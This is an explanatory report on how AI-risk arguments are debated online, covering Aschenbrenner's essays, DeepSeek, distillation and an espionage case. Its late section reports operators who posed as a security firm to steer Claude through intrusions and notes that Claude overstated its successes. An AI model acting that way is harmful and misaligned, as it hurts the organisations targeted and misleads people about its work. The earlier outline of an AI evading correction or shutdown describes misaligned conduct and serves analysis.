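# How arguments about AI risk are received online, and how online debate misrepresents people who doubt that AGI is near

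## What is the argument about, and what would count as distorting it?

Online debate about AI risk concerns whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is close, whether it endangers people, and what governments and companies should do about it. It takes place on social media and in newsletters, forums, podcasts and videos. According to eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the rival camps by the news agency AFP, warnings about the dangers grew louder in the months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio led them. People also argue about the narrower questions of whether AI companies must guard their models against spies and whether they should let anyone download them.

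### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* contrasts it with narrow AI, which performs well only in specialised domains. Definitions vary a good deal. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"*, calls AGI "an ill-defined industry term" and defines it as the point at which algorithms outpace human intellect, which is a higher bar than matching it. If someone expects AI to handle most office work by 2030 but to trail the best scientists until 2050, that same prediction puts AGI near under a definition based on ordinary jobs and far off under one based on scientific genius.

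Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive, so "short timelines" means expecting it soon. "Feel the AGI" is slang from AI laboratories for sensing that AGI is close. The phrase is most closely associated with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist. *The AGI Phenomenon*, samuel2's summary of a longer article, mentions chants of it at meetings. The summary also treats the pursuit of AGI as a quasi-religious belief system, which is roughly how outsiders tend to hear the slogan.

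Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so people worry about theft of weights, and publishing them is hard to undo. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay told Scientific American that people often confuse this with open source, which should also give outsiders enough information and code to study and modify the system. Distillation, a third way for a model's abilities to spread, means training one model on the outputs of another, which can copy much of the ability without copying the weights.

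In this report, a "doubter" is someone who thinks AGI is not near, and a "risk sceptic" is someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A person can be both or only one. "Doomer" is a label for someone who expects an AI catastrophe, and "accelerationist" is a label for someone who wants AI built faster. Both labels are often hostile.

### The basic risk argument

Not every worry about AI concerns extinction. Many people care more about biased decisions, lost jobs or military use. But the argument behind the most dramatic headlines is about losing control of a machine, and it goes roughly like this:

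1. Companies and governments keep making AI more capable, until one of them builds AGI and then superintelligence.
2. The system pursues goals on its own, without a person approving each step.
3. Nobody has a reliable way to make those goals match what people want, so they come out wrong.
4. A system far more capable than its makers can get round their attempts to correct it or switch it off.
5. A failure on that scale is permanent, so nobody gets to learn from it and try again.

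Brown (2026) reported in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that some people in the industry say AI could exterminate humanity within the decade.

The argument needs all five steps to hold, so their probabilities multiply. A reader who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up at about 33 per cent for the whole chain, while one who gives each step 50 per cent ends up at about 3 per cent. Online, those two readers would seem to belong to opposite camps. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* describes a tool built on this idea, a tree of routes to disaster in which users set their own probability for each route and see how their "P(doom)", the overall chance they give to catastrophe, changes. Adding routes raises the total, and adding steps to any one route lowers it.

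*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to extract guests' reasoning from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, and then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, meaning human extinction or something close to it, 40 per cent of the root disagreements were about what causes what, 26 per cent were about forecasts, and only 11 per cent were about values. One pair it compares is the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capability to grow gradually and countermeasures to keep up, including personal AI assistants that screen out hostile AI much as a filter screens out spam. Yampolskiy likens permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and holds that there is no second chance. Their disagreement is therefore over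 steps 4 and 5. Podcast guests are mostly experts or close to it and have hours to talk, so people who post a few sentences online may well argue differently.

### Four questions that come apart

People arguing online often treat four questions as one: when AGI will come, how dangerous it would be, what to do about it, and whether the people warning about it are sincere. Answering one of these does not settle the others.

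The general point goes back to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), a 2023 paper that has since been revised. It was prompted by a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed the letter. Other researchers who also work on AI's harms attacked it for dwelling on speculative dangers while the industry was already hurting people. Exchanges like this one produced two stereotypes: an "ethics" camp that cares about present harms and thinks the hype is unjustified, and an "alignment" camp that fears extinction and believes the hype.

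Bristow and colleagues concede that the stereotypes are partly accurate, since the camps do differ over how likely uncontrollable AI is. But they object that people also disagree about many other issues, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful tasks, whether companies gain from talk of extinction, and whether open models will pose a significant risk. Answers may correlate with the camps, but many people hold combinations of views that fit neither. The two camps also support many of the same policy proposals, so someone who rejects the hype and expects no AGI soon may still want firm regulation.

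*AI discourse analyzed*, a later and rougher analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, found similar mixtures on X (formerly Twitter). It collected about 400,000 posts from some 740 accounts that discuss AI, used a language model to summarise each account's views, and sorted the summaries into five groups.

| Group | When AGI comes | How dangerous | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic safety establishment | Within 5 to 10 years | Catastrophic but manageable | Build institutions and tests, keep developing |
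| High P(doom)ers | No date given | Kills everyone by default | Halt by international agreement |
| Frontier capability maximisers | No date given | An engineering problem | Scale up, get there first |
| Open source democratisers | No date given | Concentrated power is the danger | Open the models, regulate applications |
| Paradigm sceptics | Not imminent | Real harms already | Focus on present harms |

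The first two groups both fear catastrophe, but one wants to keep building while the other wants everyone to stop. The capability maximisers are racing towards AGI and are fairly calm about it. Real people's views will vary more than the table shows, because software wrote the summaries and then averaged them into groups.

People confuse timing and danger more easily than any other pair, understandably, because an argument about timing can answer some predictions of danger. One of the main optimistic arguments in the podcast study is that no credible near-term path to superintelligence exists. That is a good reply to someone who predicts extinction by 2035, but it doesn't address how dangerous superintelligence would be if it did come, or the harm weaker systems could do. It is also possible to doubt AI's abilities and still think it dangerous. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical.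 It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that people overstate what AI can do, and that this does damage by encouraging its use in war and health care. The website Doom or Bloom also separates the two questions in its chart of public figures, with one label for how much civilisation will change and another for whether the change is for the worse or the better.

Accusations about motive complicate the argument further. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, doubts the danger and also questions the motives of those who warn of it, promising a look behind "the billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, grant that the warnings may be self-serving but hold that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Critics of the warnings face similar suspicion. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*,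 argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the claim that AI warnings are a "psyop", but concedes that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings.

A speaker's motive deserves some weight when they ask to be taken on trust, for instance about an unreleased model that nobody outside the company can inspect, but very little when they have laid out an argument that anyone can check. A company may profit from a true warning. Bristow and colleagues allow for this when they say that talk of extinction can help a firm with publicity, recruitment, investors and regulators, whether or not the risk is real.

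Press guides that sort people into camps merge all four answers into one. AFP's guide, as eNCA published it, lists as doomers both Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Because LeCun has dismissed warnings of existential danger, the guide puts him in the go-faster camp with the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Euronews ran a piece with nearly the same headline, *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), on the same day.

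### What distortion means

Distortion is a measurable gap between what people in a debate think and what a reader of the feed would conclude they think. A debate can be rude or full of errors and still represent its participants' beliefs accurately. To measure distortion, a researcher has to define a group, then compare the share of its members who hold a view with the share readers believe hold it. The difference is called a perception gap. To attribute the gap to the feed, the researcher also has to survey people who never look at the feed, since they may have picked up the same mistaken idea from television or friends.

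Distortion has three sources, and they compound. First, people with strong views or professional reasons to post may post far more than others. Second, platforms commonly use engagement ranking, which orders a feed by predicted clicks, replies and shares, so the posts people see are not a fair sample of the posts people write. Third, readers can misinterpret what someone else wrote.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this adds up. If 100 of 1,000 researchers expect catastrophe and post five times as often as their colleagues, they write 500 of every 1,400 posts, or 36 per cent. If the ranking then shows their posts twice as often, they fill 53 per cent of the feed. If readers also mistake a tenth of the remaining posts for predictions of catastrophe, the figure reaches 57 per cent. A view that one researcher in ten holds now looks like the majority view, even though nobody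 has lied. The same arithmetic would apply to a minority who think AI is a fraud. This assumes that readers take the feed at face value, but actual readers may discount what they see.

Misreading is the hardest of the three to spot, because a listener has to fill in what a speaker leaves out. In the podcast study, Koçak and colleagues found that 76 per cent of conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise and speakers left about 40 per cent of their definitions unstated. Someone who says "this is not AGI" may mean that the technology is useless, or that it is powerful and dangerous but falls short of a strict definition. People who seem to be opponents may also hold compatible views. On existential risk, 82 per cent of the optimist and pessimist pairs reached conclusions that could not both be right, but on AI's effect on human relationships only 26 per cent did.

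### Where the argument happens

X is the most important site for this argument. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) describes it as a place where model releases, research papers, job moves and resignations often appear before other media report them. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in a thread there that drew over 100 million views, and a colleague added that he saw a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade. The two employees' posts led to intense news coverage.

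The reason is that people who build AI had gathered on X before Musk bought the company in 2022, and they mostly stayed. Size does not explain it, since the rival platform Threads had 141.5 million daily mobile users in January 2026 against X's 125 million, and AI enthusiasts are a tiny part of X's audience. Many other scientists left. PsyPost's *Scientists say X (formerly Twitter) has lost its professional edge* reports a survey in which nearly 40 per cent had deleted their accounts and almost half rarely used them. Shiffman (2025) points to reporting that academics mostly moved to Bluesky, a smaller rival. Readers of X therefore hear more from people who build AI than from researchers in other fields.

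X's influence on policy is harder to establish. QOSHE's *How Elon Musk's X Shapes the AI Boom* (2026), a repost of a column by John Herrman of New York magazine, calls the whole industry "addicted to X" and says that policy discussions unfold there. According to AFP, investors with considerable influence in the White House, such as Marc Andreessen, use X to fight what they call a doomsday "cult". These accounts are good evidence that people close to power argue on X, but weaker evidence of how much their staff read there or how much of it they believe.

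Other venues carry different parts of the debate. Forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum host long technical posts, newsletters respond to that week's arguments on X, and Reddit's topic boards, podcasts and live video shows bring in people who follow none of those. Attitudes to AI also vary by venue. *AI discourse analyzed* reports difficulty finding even one Bluesky post that plainly treated AI as a force for good, but it found a good deal of praise for AI on Truth Social, a network popular with the American right. Its Truth Social sample was small and of poor quality.

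## How did people online answer the 2024 warning that China would steal AI secrets?

On 4 June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays warning that the United States was about to hand the secrets of AGI to China. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control superintelligence, until the company fired him that spring. By his own account, the firing came after he sent the board a memo about weak security. He was also raising money for an investment fund based on the same forecasts.

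The press took Aschenbrenner seriously. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) cautioned that he relied on a lot of speculation, but called his 165 pages a useful and "eye-opening" account of what senior people in Silicon Valley were discussing. On X, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder wrote that she was rethinking her life plans, while others jeered. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, collected dozens of the reactions and answered many of them. His collection is good evidence of what people argued, but he chose which reactions to include, did not count them and had strong views of his own, so it is a poor guide to how common each argument was.

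### From a trend line to locked laboratories

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, his first chapter, Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. The computing power used to train leading models had grown about threefold a year, and better algorithms had the effect of another threefold a year. Over four years those two rates multiply to roughly 10,000-fold. His best guess for the four years after GPT-4 was higher, about 100,000-fold, within a range from a thousand to a million. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had been about that size, and he likened it to the difference between a preschooler and a clever high-school pupil. He therefore expected another such jump, though he admitted that "the error bars are large" and that progress might stall when developers ran out of text to train on.

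In *Lock Down the Labs*, he distinguished between stealing model weights and stealing algorithmic secrets, meaning the methods for building better models. Weights would give a thief a finished system, but he thought GPT-4's were hardly worth stealing. Algorithmic secrets worried him more, because he believed that laboratories were then working out the methods for AGI. He estimated that these secrets would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips raised Chinese laboratories' costs perhaps threefold. He predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security.

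Some of his evidence for weak security can be checked. Google DeepMind had rated itself at level 0 on a scale where, by his reading, a laboratory would need level 3 to keep out North Korea and level 4 to have a chance against the most capable states. He also quoted a US indictment that described a Google employee copying source code into Apple Notes, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them. But his remarks about researchers giving away secrets at San Francisco parties are hearsay, although he had worked at one of the laboratories and presumably went to some of the parties.

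Then he argued that the lead matters more than anything else. In *The Free World Must Prevail* he compared a lead of a year or more in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. He wanted the lead partly for safety, because the United States could stop for six months to check that a system was under control if it had a two-year lead, but could not stop at all if it was only two months ahead. He thought an early safety treaty with China "fanciful", since either side could gain so much by secretly breaking it. He wanted to make a deal later, once China could see that it had lost.

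He therefore argued that the laboratories must tighten security, starting with the sort of precautions that secretive trading firms already take. For a second stage, as Chinese efforts grew, he wanted data centres cut off from the internet, researchers working in secure government-style facilities, intensive vetting and limits on staff leaving. He thought only the government could manage this stage. To the objection that security slows research, he replied that the country would be better off with 90 per cent of the pace, kept as a national advantage, than with no advantage at all.

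Aschenbrenner cited a precedent from 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. A German physicist got the same measurement wrong and had no published figure to check it against, so the German programme turned to heavy water. The case is good evidence that secrecy can work in science. But Dubach (2026), reviewing the forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a post on a personal blog, notes that a bomb also needed uranium-235 or plutonium, which states could control, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them without limit.

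Mowshowitz thought the case for better security held regardless of the rest of the argument, because the laboratories' defences were poor even against ordinary commercial theft. He was much less sure of the timeline, giving about a 50 per cent chance that the trends would turn into abilities roughly as Aschenbrenner expected.

### What he wrote about open models

Mowshowitz summarised Aschenbrenner's view of open models as "Open source is a distraction". In his summary, open models would not keep up, so people could have their "years-behind toys" while the government protected the major laboratories. That is a fair guess at what the essays imply, but it is blunter than the text. In its chapter on security, Situational Awareness predicts that open models would fall further behind, and never calls them a distraction. It explains that they were "pretty good" in 2024 because researchers had published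 nearly everything until a couple of years before, but the leading laboratories had since stopped publishing. The chapter on timelines adds that open source "will have a much harder time competing".

The summary leaves out a condition of the prediction. Aschenbrenner expected a few American laboratories to pull far ahead unless they leaked their methods. If they did, others could catch up, presumably including open developers. He also noted that Chinese companies were already building on American open releases, citing Yi-34B, a Chinese model with essentially the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. He treated this as a sign of Chinese weakness and did not ask Meta to stop. He objected to leaving the newest methods where others could take them, so people who defended open models as if he had called for a ban were defending something he had mostly not criticized.

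Mowshowitz thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that open models would fall further behind, but they didn't, at least not in the way Aschenbrenner expected. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the clearest miss among Aschenbrenner's major predictions.

### The replies

Mowshowitz was most exasperated by people who replied that America should publish its secrets before China could steal them. He said a "remarkable number" of people proposed this, and answered sarcastically, "That'll show them." In the same few lines he dismissed people who "do not feel the AGI" and people who thought it wrong to stoke such fears, then reminded his readers that Twitter is not real life. That may well be true, but he gave no such reminder about the praise he reprinted, though much of it also came from social media. One admirer there,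 for example, compared the essays to Szilard's 1939 letter about the atomic bomb.

Ritwik Gupta praised the essays but argued, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, that real innovation happens in the open, so America must publish to stay competitive. Mowshowitz agreed that open sharing speeds up development and spreads useful AI, and wrote that someone could reasonably think this matters more than beating China. But he did not accept that open models are how America beats China, and said he was confused about how that claim was not "Obvious Nonsense".

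Others objected to the warning itself. One called it fear-mongering and wanted the government to vet who receives chips rather than target researchers who come to America because they love the work. By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist. The charge also appeared outside X, in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *Situational-awareness.ai, a brief writeup by Leopold Aschenbrenner*. The first reply mentions xenophobia, and the thread also includes a complaint that there are "far more present dangers than AGI". Mowshowitz answered that states spy on each other all the time. He also said banning foreigners from the labs would be absurd, and recalled the old line that the Allies won the Second World War because their German scientists were better than the enemy's.

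That answer addresses the accusation of racism better than the worry about researchers. Even if China has spies in American laboratories, a crackdown can still harm many innocent people of Chinese origin. Aschenbrenner's second stage, with its constant monitoring and restrictions on leaving, would give those people good reason to ask who would be harmed.

Others disputed the date. Emmett Shear, a technology executive, agreed that models would continue along the trend but thought the labels on Aschenbrenner's graph assumed the conclusion, since GPT-4 knew far more than any high-school pupil but was worse than a preschooler at handling what it had not seen before. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar complaint. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible only because nobody knew how far away it was, and that a straight line on a graph did not change that. Yudkowsky is as worried about AI as almost anyone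 in the debate, so rejecting the graph did not make someone a doubter of near-term AGI, let alone a sceptic about AI risk.

A last group said that talk of a race would produce one. Sam Harsimony asked readers to imagine how much worse off the world would be with a "solar arms race", and pointed out that Chinese officials could read the essays too. Richard Ngo, a former colleague of Aschenbrenner's at OpenAI, thought a reckless race was far less inevitable than the essays implied. Mowshowitz largely agreed. Although he defended Aschenbrenner's warning, he was closer to some of the critics on whether to race. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an earlier post about a long interview, he rejected the idea that cooperation must fail, and said that if it was impossible, American unwillingness was a more likely reason than Chinese unwillingness. He still called Aschenbrenner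 "a worthy opponent".

#### A bet and a middle position

The exchange that Mowshowitz put forward as a "fun pure" example of a bad take was between Grady Booch, a well-known software engineer, and someone posting as Eric Schmidt. Booch wrote that so much in the paper was "profoundly, embarrassingly, staggeringly wrong" that he did not know where to begin. Schmidt asked whether he would bet money, at odds, on some part of it being wrong. Booch said he did not bet with suckers who he knew would lose their money. Schmidt replied that he was a multimillionaire and could afford it. (The former head of Google has the same name, but he is a billionaire, so this may be another man.)

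Nobody had specified a bet, so this doesn't show that Booch lost his nerve. Taken literally, Schmidt's offer was a bet on whether "some part" of 165 pages of forecasts was wrong, and Booch would almost certainly have won it. A useful bet would have named an event and a date, such as whether an AI system could do a given research job by the end of 2027. Booch explained elsewhere that he objected to the timeline and the description of what current AI could do, but the version of the exchange that spreads most easily leaves this out. Mowshowitz noted the explanation and called this a fine place to object, as long as one gives reasons.

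The journalist Kelsey Piper objected to both sides. She found it outrageous to call fear of Chinese espionage racist, and just as outrageous to start an arms race because someone else would otherwise win it. She asked for honesty about how uncertain everything was, a strong safety culture inside laboratories, and a serious international effort to avoid a second Cold War. Her position shows that someone can want better security without wanting an arms race. She left open what to do if the other government refuses to cooperate, and Aschenbrenner would have pressed her on that.

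Aschenbrenner would also have objected to the claim that he wanted a race. Mowshowitz, who discussed a draft of his response with him, reported that Aschenbrenner firmly rejected the simple argument that the race is inevitable and America must therefore do everything to win. He thought a close race would almost certainly end badly, and wanted America to have a secure lead so that it would not have to run one. Critics who said he wanted a race were making the same kind of mistake that his defenders made about doubters. He was no more careful with his own opponents, describing "doomers" as ossified and accusing accelerationists of "shallow Twitter shitposting" in *Parting Thoughts*.

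### Longer answers

The fullest reply from a doubter is Trent Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), an essay for Lawfare, a site about law and national security. Kannegieter identified four "leaps of faith": that GPT-4 was comparable to a clever high-school pupil, that models could reason, that a shortage of training data would not hold them back, and that researchers would stop them inventing facts. He pointed to puzzles on which the best model scored 43 per cent and people averaged 84, and to multiplication of numbers with five or more digits, on which GPT-4 never scored above 10 per cent.

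Later progress has weakened the technical half of this essay. Aschenbrenner had predicted that models would improve greatly if they could work on a problem for longer before answering, and Dubach notes that OpenAI released a model of this kind within months. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the best score rose from about 60 per cent when Aschenbrenner wrote to 94 per cent in 2026. Simply asserting that language models can't reason is no longer a good argument that AGI is far off.

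Kannegieter also made an argument that doesn't depend on those scores: even if AGI is coming, the right policy depends on when. A government with three years left could justify nearly anything, including nationalising laboratories, shutting out foreign researchers or banning some large models. But if thirteen years remained, those measures might do more harm than good, because they would discourage the people whose work would make AI safer. He cited a survey in which AI researchers estimated that the chance of automating their own work would reach 50 per cent only by 2060. He also wrote that a delay was no reason to stop caring, and praised the people who had raised alarms inside OpenAI.

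He worried that the warning would frighten people as well as mislead them. He called "selling false existential stakes" dangerous because leaders who believe in such stakes can excuse almost any act, and he gave the red scares, the coups in Latin America and the Vietnam War as examples.

Securitisation theory, from the study of international relations, gives this worry a more general form. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security*. They argued that an issue becomes a matter of security when a speaker persuades an audience that something it values faces a threat to its existence. The audience then accepts emergency measures it would normally refuse, such as secrecy or limits on people's rights, and the issue moves out of ordinary politics.

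Aschenbrenner's essays fit the pattern closely. The free world is in danger, the threat is a Chinese government with superintelligence, and the measures include monitoring staff and a state project to build AGI. Under the theory, it also matters who is said to be in danger, because that affects which emergency measure seems obvious. An agreement between rivals seems obvious if people see a danger to humanity, whereas a danger to the nation makes it seem obvious to build superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner described both dangers at length and feared self-destruction as well as defeat, but most of what he asked governments to do follows from the danger to the nation.

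Users of securitisation theory sometimes forget that it describes how a warning affects an audience, not whether the warning is true. Szilard also persuaded people to accept secrecy by invoking a threat to their survival, and the German bomb programme was real. Showing that Aschenbrenner was securitising AI establishes that his claims could do harm if they are false, but a critic still has to show that they are false.

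Jordan, in *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, accepts that AGI may be near but argues that tighter security could make the race to build it worse. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one or gain a military advantage from it, so few would pay to do it. If theft were impossible, whoever reached AGI first could dominate everyone else, which would give them every reason to hurry. The argument is clever, but it concerns two extremes. If Aschenbrenner was right, the world of 2024 was fairly close to the insecure one, and laboratories were spending billions anyway. A company can earn a lot from a model before a thief catches up. Mowshowitz argued that there is no point in America hurrying on software at all while China can steal the weights.

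### Is "openness beats China" nonsense?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how two sensible people can disagree completely about publishing. Suppose openness brings 1 unit of benefit, through faster research and cheaper products, and losing a decisive technology to a rival does 100 units of harm. Openness is then the better policy only if the chance that it causes that loss is below 1 per cent.

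Two people can agree that the benefit is worth 1 and the possible loss 100, do the sum correctly, and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the probability of the loss. If one puts it at 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is 0.1, a tenth of the benefit. If the other puts it at 20 per cent, the expected loss is 20, twenty times the benefit. The second person then thinks the first is giving the country's most important secrets to its main rival, while the first thinks the second is wrecking a productive system of open science over a fantasy.

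Their verdicts also depend on how large the ordinary benefit is:

| Chance that publishing causes the loss | Expected loss | If openness is worth 1 | If openness is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | Publish | Publish |
| 3% | 3 | Keep secret | Publish |
| 20% | 20 | Keep secret | Keep secret |

The claim that open research helps with "beating China" can make sense if someone thinks AGI is decades away. Beating China then means something like having better companies and universities for the next twenty years, and open research may well help with that. Mowshowitz took the claim to be about a race to superintelligence, because that was the subject of the essays. When he wrote that some people "do not feel the AGI", he described a different forecast as a feeling they lacked, and didn't explain that whether open research helps depends on the forecast.

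Expecting AGI to arrive late may not be enough to put a doubter below 1 per cent. The survey Kannegieter cited gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2060. Spreading that chance evenly over the 36 years from 2024 is crude, but it gives about 14 per cent for the first ten years. Someone with that view is a doubter by most standards but still can't dismiss the possibility of AGI in the next decade.

The doubter has a second, better argument. Publishing a method in 2024 can lose America the contest only if the method still matters when AGI arrives. If that happens in 2055, it probably won't, because researchers will have replaced it several times or their rivals will have found it on their own. A long timeline therefore lowers the chance of losing this way for two reasons, and an estimate of 0.1 per cent no longer seems strange, because AGI is unlikely in the near future and today's secrets will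 be worth less to whoever builds it later.

### Where this defence of the doubters fails

None of this helps someone who says both that AI will decide the contest with China and that America should publish its AI secrets, because that person has already accepted that the stakes and the probability are high. A contest depends on the gap between the two sides, and publication gives both sides the same methods. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that American laboratories have five times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and secret methods that make each chip ten times as productive. Their advantage is fifty to one, and publishing the methods would reduce it to five to one. To make up the difference, openness would have to speed up American research tenfold relative to Chinese research, even though Chinese researchers can read the same papers.

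One of two possible replies is that China already has everything. Aschenbrenner quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that Chinese spies had fully penetrated the American laboratories and were getting "nightly downloads" of their research and code. If that is so, secrecy mainly keeps the methods from other Americans. Someone could give AI a 20 per cent chance of deciding the contest and still think that publishing adds only a 2 per cent chance of losing the lead in that case. The overall risk would then be 0.4 per cent, which is below the threshold. This is the best version of the proposal to publish before China can steal, and Mowshowitz's joke doesn't answer it. But it relies on security being hopeless, whereas Aschenbrenner thought that only dozens of people at each laboratory really needed to know the details of a given breakthrough, few enough to vet and watch. It also leaves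 out countries such as North Korea, which may be much worse at stealing secrets but could read whatever was published.

The other way to avoid the contradiction is to argue that the contest is over adoption. If AI decides the rivalry because the world's businesses and governments will depend on whichever country's models they adopt, then giving models away could be a sound way to win. People who argue this should tell readers that they no longer mean a weapon that one side might get first.

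Even if AGI is far off, Chinese intelligence may still have been trying to get into American laboratories in 2024, so a long timeline doesn't support the reply that the warning was mere prejudice. Nor does it justify leaving the laboratories' security as it was. People who doubt that AGI is near have good reason to resist sealed buildings and limits on who may resign, since these are expensive and make sense only if AGI is close. But the precautions of a careful trading firm are much cheaper, and even a company that expects to sell only office software has reason to take them.

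## How has the online quarrel over spying and open models changed since 2024?

### DeepSeek gives a model away

Seven months after Aschenbrenner published his essays, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and let anyone download its weights. A week later, on 27 January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Investors had read that DeepSeek spent only $5.6 million on training, and some concluded that the industry would need far fewer chips.

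Prominent people on every side took DeepSeek's R1 as confirmation of their own views. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which published open models itself, wrote that open models were overtaking proprietary ones, not that China was overtaking the United States. Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", framing it as a matter of national rivalry. Dario Amodei argued in an essay that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the industry's trend, and that export controls on chips now mattered more than before. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects by Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, describes the charge as tricking OpenAI's service into revealing a model's hidden reasoning.

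DeepSeek was fairly candid about the $5.6 million figure. Its technical report on V3, the model underneath R1, gave the sum as the cost of the final training run and said that it left out earlier research and experiments. Online, people repeated it as the price of catching up with OpenAI. In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI called the figure misleading in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* because it also leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek took from American models.

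The agencies say that DeepSeek used this data to train R1 and V3. That may well be true, but most of the models they say it copied, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after January 2025 and so cannot have been used to train the version of R1 that frightened investors that month. Perhaps the agencies mean the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later that year. Their list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are old enough to have been used for the original R1.

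R1 was more than a copy. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* cites the research group Epoch AI, which counts two of DeepSeek's design changes as real advances. One compresses a model's record of the text it has read so far. The other divides the network into many small parts, only a few of which work on any given word. LeCun was right that open models were catching up, but "overtaking" was too strong, since R1 roughly matched a model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier.

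### Spies use a closed model

In 2024 people worried that Chinese spies would steal from AI companies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) instead described a group that used Anthropic's model, Claude, to steal from other organisations. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state. The group aimed Claude at about thirty targets and got into a few. The operators broke the work into small tasks and told Claude that it was helping a security firm test defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a handful of decisions in each intrusion. Claude also overstated its successes, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work.

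Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, wrote on X that this would "destroy us" sooner than people thought unless the country made AI regulation a national priority "tomorrow". LeCun told him that he was "being played" by people who wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that a company shapes to hurt its competitors. He said they were scaring everyone with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* presents the two posts together.

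LeCun had some grounds for doubting the study. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces for other defenders to check. The company also first reported that the attack made thousands of requests per second, then had to correct this to thousands of requests, often several per second. But the case had very little to do with open models. The spies used a closed model that Anthropic sells over the internet, so a law written in response would have applied to Anthropic first. Murphy's post did not mention open models, and Anthropic did not ask for limits on them in its report.

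LeCun had already made this argument in a 2023 post, preserved in a forum thread titled *Regulate Us!*. He warned that if open source AI was "regulated out of existence", a few companies in China and on America's West Coast would control what people read and see. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture through "fear-mongering" in October 2025, a month before the espionage report. Neither man's argument originated with the hacking, though it could still be right.

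Both sides missed better arguments. Spies used Claude even though Anthropic had kept its weights private, which counts against the idea that closing a model keeps it out of the wrong hands. But Anthropic also noticed the campaign, banned the accounts and warned the victims, which nobody could have done if the spies had been running an open model on their own computers.

### The copying accusations

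On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. DeepSeek, the only one of the three that most Americans had heard of, accounted for about 150,000, or under 1 per cent.

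Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so by its account the laboratories went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

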